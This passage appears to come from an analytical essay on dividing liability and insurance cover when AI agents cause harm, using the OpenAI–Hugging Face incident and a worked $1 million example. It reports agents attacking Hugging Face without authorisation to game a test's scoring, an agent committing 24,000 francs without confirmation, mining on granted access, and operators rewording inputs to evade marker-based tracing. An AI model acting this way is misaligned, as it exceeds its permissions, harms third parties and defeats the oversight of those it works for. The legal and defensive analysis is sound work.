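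Identity documents collected for access checks can leak. In October 2025 Discord said that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed images of government IDs from about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to prove their age. Strict checks can also push honest people towards the resellers Qian studied, who collect what their customers type.

The burden is easier to justify for a few dangerous models than for all models. A provider can reasonably ask a security firm who its staff are and what they are testing before giving it a model that can break into networks, much as a company that buys explosives must answer similar questions. The same questions would be excessive for someone who wants help with a cover letter. Knowing who uses the restricted models also protects honest users. If a provider cannot tell which of its customers are foreign nationals, it can obey an order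 like the one in June only by switching the model off for every customer.

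## Dividing the loss among several parties

Many parties contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI ran the test, JFrog supplied the package software with the flaw, somebody left an application open on Modal, Hugging Face users had published their own credentials, and Hugging Face's systems had flaws too. In tests like Anthropic's, an outside evaluator may also have set up the network. If a court finds several parties careless, it has to divide one loss among them.

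It can take more than one attempt to identify the parties responsible. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face corrected its account of the Modal application on 30 July. An unknown third party had deployed the application under the name CyberGym, with an endpoint that the original CyberGym software does not have. A claim against that software's maintainers would therefore have named the wrong defendant.

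### Fault, joint liability and contribution

Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each careless party a percentage of the blame, and the victim's award is reduced by its own percentage. A victim that lost $1 million and was 10 percent at fault would recover $900,000. In California a victim can recover something even if it was mostly to blame, while many other states bar the claim once the victim's share reaches or passes half. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, a victim whose carelessness contributed to the loss generally recovers nothing.

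Hugging Face's share of the loss would be debatable. Its controls blocked 84 attempts to reach stores of credentials and cluster keys, according to Dubach, but the agents still opened one secret object that held 136 keys.

How much the victim can collect from each party depends on the liability rule as well as the percentages. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any liable party, which may then claim contribution from the others for their shares. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, and the victim bears the loss of any share it cannot collect.

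Since 1986, liability in California has been joint for economic losses and several for harms such as pain and suffering. A company's repair bill is an economic loss, so the joint rule would normally apply. In Texas, a defendant is generally liable for the whole award only if it was more than 50 percent responsible.

These rules matter when one wrongdoer is a thief nobody can find. Under joint liability, a provider whose careless controls let the thief in may have to pay for the whole loss. Under several liability, a jury that can assign fault to the thief might put most of it there, and the victim would collect very little.

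### Contract terms

Companies can change these results in advance by contract. An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's loss, a cap limits how much a party can owe, and an exclusion removes liability for certain losses, such as lost profits. The terms that make cloud customers pay for usage by someone with stolen credentials also assign a loss in advance.

Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has told investors about uncapped indemnities. A company that gives an indemnity with no upper limit may owe far more than its share of the fault.

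A contract normally binds only the parties to it. If OpenAI's licence from JFrog contained a cap on liability, the cap would not stop Hugging Face from suing JFrog. Courts also refuse to enforce some terms. California's Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury.

### A $1 million loss

In this invented example, a developer gives a hacking test more network access than it needs. Its AI agents exploit an unknown flaw in a supplier's package software and reach the internet. They take over another company's application, which has an endpoint that requires no login, and use it to attack a fourth company. The fourth company, which was careful, spends $1 million on repairs.

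In this example, the law lets the victim recover this kind of loss, and a jury finds the developer 70 percent at fault, the endpoint's owner 20 percent and the supplier 10 percent. The developer started the dangerous activity and chose the network rules. The endpoint's owner skipped an easy precaution but did not start the activity.

The supplier's share is the most doubtful, because supplying software with an unknown flaw is not careless in itself. The supplier's 10 percent makes sense only if a reasonable supplier would have found the flaw. Otherwise the supplier owes nothing in negligence. If the other two then split the whole loss in the same ratio as before, the developer owes about $778,000 and the endpoint's owner about $222,000.

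| Situation | Developer pays | Supplier pays | Endpoint's owner pays | Victim is left with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay | $700,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Endpoint's owner is insolvent, joint liability | $875,000 | $125,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Endpoint's owner is insolvent, several liability | $700,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Developer is insolvent, joint liability | $0 | $333,333 | $666,667 | $0 |
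| Developer is insolvent, several liability | $0 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 |
| Supplier's contract caps what it owes the developer at $25,000, joint liability | $775,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Victim's contract caps what the developer owes it at $100,000, several liability | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |

In the joint-liability rows where one party is insolvent, the solvent parties split its share in proportion to their fault, as a California appeal court required in *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983). If the endpoint's owner cannot pay its $200,000, the developer owes another $175,000 (70/80) and the supplier another $25,000 (10/80).

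The developer's insolvency shows why businesses dislike joint liability, since a supplier that was 10 percent at fault pays a third of the loss. But several liability leaves $700,000 with the victim, which was not at fault. If somebody has to cover an insolvent wrongdoer's share, I think the other wrongdoers have less reason to object than the victim does.

Because of the supplier's cap, who bears $75,000 of the loss depends on whom the victim chooses to pursue rather than on fault. In the table, the victim is assumed to collect the whole $1 million from the developer, which then claims contribution from the supplier and can get only $25,000. If the victim had collected $100,000 directly from the supplier, the cap would not have applied, and the developer would have borne $75,000 less.

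In the last row, the victim itself agreed to the cap, perhaps as the developer's customer. Under joint liability, it might try to collect the missing $600,000 from the other two parties, who would reply that they should not have to pay for a discount the victim gave someone else.

### The cheapest way to prevent the loss

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should fall on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that passes the Hand formula, and nobody spends more than necessary to prevent the same loss. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) applies a similar principle to AI agents, assigning responsibility to whoever can best prevent, monitor or control the risk.

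Suppose the attack in the example had a 5 percent chance of happening without precautions, so the expected loss was $50,000. A login on the endpoint would cost $500. It would cut the risk by only a fifth, because the agents could look for another machine to attack from, but that would still reduce the expected loss by $10,000. Tighter network rules would cost the developer $20,000 and cut the risk by nine tenths, reducing the expected loss by $45,000.

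The login is by far the cheaper precaution. If the law therefore put the whole loss on the endpoint's owner, the developer would have no reason to spend its $20,000, and an expected loss of $40,000 would remain. If the law put the whole loss on the developer instead, the developer would tighten its rules, and an expected loss of only $5,000 would remain. The principle therefore gives a sensible result only if "cheapest" accounts for the harm each precaution prevents. In this example, the developer would then bear the loss.

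Each precaution is worth taking even when the other is in place. With the network rules tightened, the login still costs $500 and saves $1,000. Dividing the loss by fault encourages both precautions, because each company can avoid its share by taking its own.

### Three proposals for AI agents

Dubach assigns controls by ownership. Whoever runs a test controls its goal, model, tools and initial environment. Infrastructure providers control the dependencies and isolation within their own services, and an affected third party controls its own detection and response. This divides the security work, but a court would still have to decide how much each party pays.

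Zhang and Xu study agents, such as shopping assistants, that act inside a user's account on somebody else's platform. They divide primary responsibility among the agent's provider, the platform, the account holder and an independent body that certifies agents as safe. They use an economic model to argue for certification, but acknowledge that the model does not produce a unique liability rule.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, divides fault according to how the person and the agent worked together. In one case, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client sets the goal but not the method. The developer or deployer may therefore be liable for letting an agent make such commitments without a spending limit or a confirmation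 step. The user would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts.

If an agent abandons the user's goal altogether, Yao would free the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

| Party | Dubach | Zhang and Xu | Yao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The test's goal, model, tools and environment | Unsafe acts, or acts beyond what the user authorised | Risky steps taken without confirmation, and any abandonment of the user's goal |
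| Software supplier or host | Dependencies and isolation in its own service | Careless login or interface security, if it is the platform | A possible share, if its tool lacked limits |
| User | No separate role | Malicious instructions, or overriding required warnings | Methods the user controlled or knowingly approved |
| Victim | Its own detection and response | No separate role, unless it is the platform | No separate role, unless it is the user |

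These differences would change how the loss is divided in the $1 million example. Under Dubach's scheme, the developer, the supplier and the endpoint's owner would each bear some responsibility, and the parties could dispute how quickly the victim responded. Under Zhang and Xu's table, most of the loss would fall on the developer, and there is no obvious place for the supplier of an obscure package service. Yao's approach would also focus on the developer.

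Dubach's scheme also has a gap, because responsibilities can overlap. JFrog wrote the package software, but OpenAI hosted its own copy, so OpenAI was both the owner of the test and an infrastructure provider. The scheme does not settle how to divide responsibility for an unknown flaw between the company that wrote the software and the company that ran it.

Yao's approach is hard to apply to a developer's own tests. Yao would have a court check whether a person set a goal, whether logged steps connect that goal to the harm, whether the harmful step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. OpenAI had assigned its agents a goal, and they pursued it by attacking Hugging Face without authorisation to learn how the test would score them. Yao would then weigh the user's control against the developer's design, but OpenAI was both user and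 developer. Strict product liability would not help either, since most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never sold.

Burgess (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about users in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that responsibility lies with whoever accepts and uses a service, because they can always refuse it. On this view, the user who wanted a place in a full fitness class would bear final responsibility for using the agent at all, while Yao would look first at the developer that let the agent break into the booking software.

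Burgess's principle works reasonably well for a company that chooses an agent and can switch to another, but poorly for a victim that never chose the agent. Burgess does make the agent responsible for resolving any problems involving third parties, and accepts that negligence could shift the blame.

### Linking an action to a workload, an account and a permission

A court cannot assign shares without records from several companies. In the example, the victim's log might show that an attack command arrived from the endpoint owner's machine at 02:14. The endpoint owner's log has to show who controlled that machine at 02:14. The developer's network log should identify the container connected to it, and its job records should identify the workload in that container and the person who launched it. The developer's identity records should show which account and credential the workload used, and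 what that credential allowed at the time.

The last record must be dated. OpenAI removed its shared credential from new workloads in early July, so an investigator who looked only at the settings after that would be misled about those in June. Investigators also cannot use a shared credential to trace an action to one workload, because it leads to every workload that used it. If two companies' clocks differ by three minutes and thousands of agents are running, matching times will not identify the right agent. Dubach therefore recommends recording model actions, tool calls, identity events and network events on a single clock.

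The records can change how much each party owes. If they show that the developer had blocked outside connections and that one opened only because of the supplier's flaw, the developer's 70 percent share seems too high.

Much of this evidence belongs to the company it could hurt most. After the July attack, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for the agents' full execution traces and $100 million worth of compute. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) describes the request as an alternative to a lawsuit. At $2 per GPU-hour, $100 million would pay for about 5,700 GPUs running for a year. That figure was an opening demand and would give a court little evidence of what Hugging Face lost.

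Yao proposes that developers or deployers keep tamper-evident logs of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. If logs are missing or selective, a court could assume that the missing records would have counted against the party that controlled them. Courts can already punish a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit, but they have less power over a company that never recorded anything. Yao's rule would remove the advantage of keeping poor records.

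### Tracing an unknown agent

Sometimes a victim does not know whose agent attacked it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find the account behind an agent. The victim reports the attack to an authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, which plants a distinctive marker where the agent will read it. If the agent passes the marker to a model that a vendor hosts, the vendor can search its logs from a narrow period for the marker and find the account.

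A marker can be as simple as an unusual filename or reference code. When the agent's operator was not trying to hide, the search found every code that reached the model. Ordinary processing, such as summarising a web page, sometimes removed a code before it reached the model.

An operator who wants to hide can reword everything before the model sees it. The researchers countered this by planting combinations of less obvious properties, such as a caller's mood or a web page's layout, and counting a match when enough of them appeared in a session. The table gives results for five planted properties.

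| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

If 10,000 unrelated conversations were active during the search period, a 1.5 percent false-match rate would flag about 150 of them along with the right one. A stricter rule, requiring six of nine planted properties to appear, cuts false matches to 0.2 percent, or about 20 conversations, but finds the right one only 79 percent of the time. Such a list would give an investigator useful leads, but a court would need more evidence before making any account holder pay.

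The tests were also fairly artificial. The conversations were synthetic, and the hacking results come from fifteen custom exercises with a small model. For web pages and hacking exercises, the marked samples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

The method assumes that a vendor hosts the model, keeps logs and searches them honestly, and that somebody can put a marker in the agent's path. It does not work for an operator that runs a model on its own machines. Chocron and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack to illustrate the problem, but it also exposes a weakness in their solution. OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator, so it would have had to search for evidence against itself and include its internal test runs in the search.

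### What insurers cover

A victim with cyber insurance may not have to wait for the loss to be divided. The insurer can pay first and then usually take over the victim's claims against the careless parties, so two or three insurers may end up arguing over each party's share.

Most cyber policies are written for losses caused by a specific security event, such as unauthorised access. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) points out that an agent can cause a loss without such an event, by using access its owner deliberately gave it. In its example, a company lets an agent into its network to fix security weaknesses, and the agent exploits one and exposes sensitive data.

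Insurers' policies therefore reflect something like the unauthorised-access view. Hugging Face's loss came from an obvious break-in, so it resembles the losses these policies were written to cover. ROME's mining began with access that its developer had granted, so a claim for the lost GPU time could easily fail.

Some insurers have made their cover for AI explicit. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reports that Beazley confirmed in September that its cyber and technology-liability policies cover AI-related risks, and that CFC was adding similar wording. Beazley said its existing cyber cover already included these risks, so the change mostly removes doubt. Its head of cyber risks promised protection "in the event of a cyber attack, AI-driven or otherwise", but insurers and policyholders could still dispute whether an agent's misuse of access it was granted is an attack.

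According to Claims Journal, some in the insurance industry are discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply to losses that a single model causes at many companies at once. Another would apply when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber event. Specialist policies from Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL cover risks such as a model performing badly or giving false answers.

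General liability insurance, which mainly covers injury and property damage, is moving the other way. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, lists them:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury.
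- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work.

Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, the Insurance Services Office's parent company, told Jergler that without exclusions an insurer might refuse to insure a customer. In July he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

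Insurance exclusions for generative AI could affect companies that do not use AI. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 35 08, removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI and does not require that the AI belong to the policyholder. Suppose an AI agent takes over an endpoint that a company left without a login, and uses it to shut down a factory's cooling system. The company's insurer could argue that the damage arose out of AI. The company would reply that it arose out of the missing login, which was the company's only mistake. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects a new generation of disputes over what these exclusions cover.

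For purely digital losses, the forms will often change little, because general liability policies commonly exclude damage to electronic data anyway.

Most insurers' policy wording still does not mention AI, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle has a commercial interest because brokers earn money by arranging cover, but a company whose policy does not mention AI may not learn whether AI losses are covered until it makes a claim.

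Compulsory insurance would help with the insolvent parties in the $1 million example. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends it for some uses of AI, partly because whoever causes the harm may be unable to pay. If the law had required the developer to insure its tests for $1 million, the developer's insolvency would not have cost the victim or the other two companies anything.

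A requirement like that works only for losses that insurers are willing and able to cover, and Anthropic's warning to investors suggests that they would not cover the largest ones. According to Sellers, insurance did not fully cover even the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.
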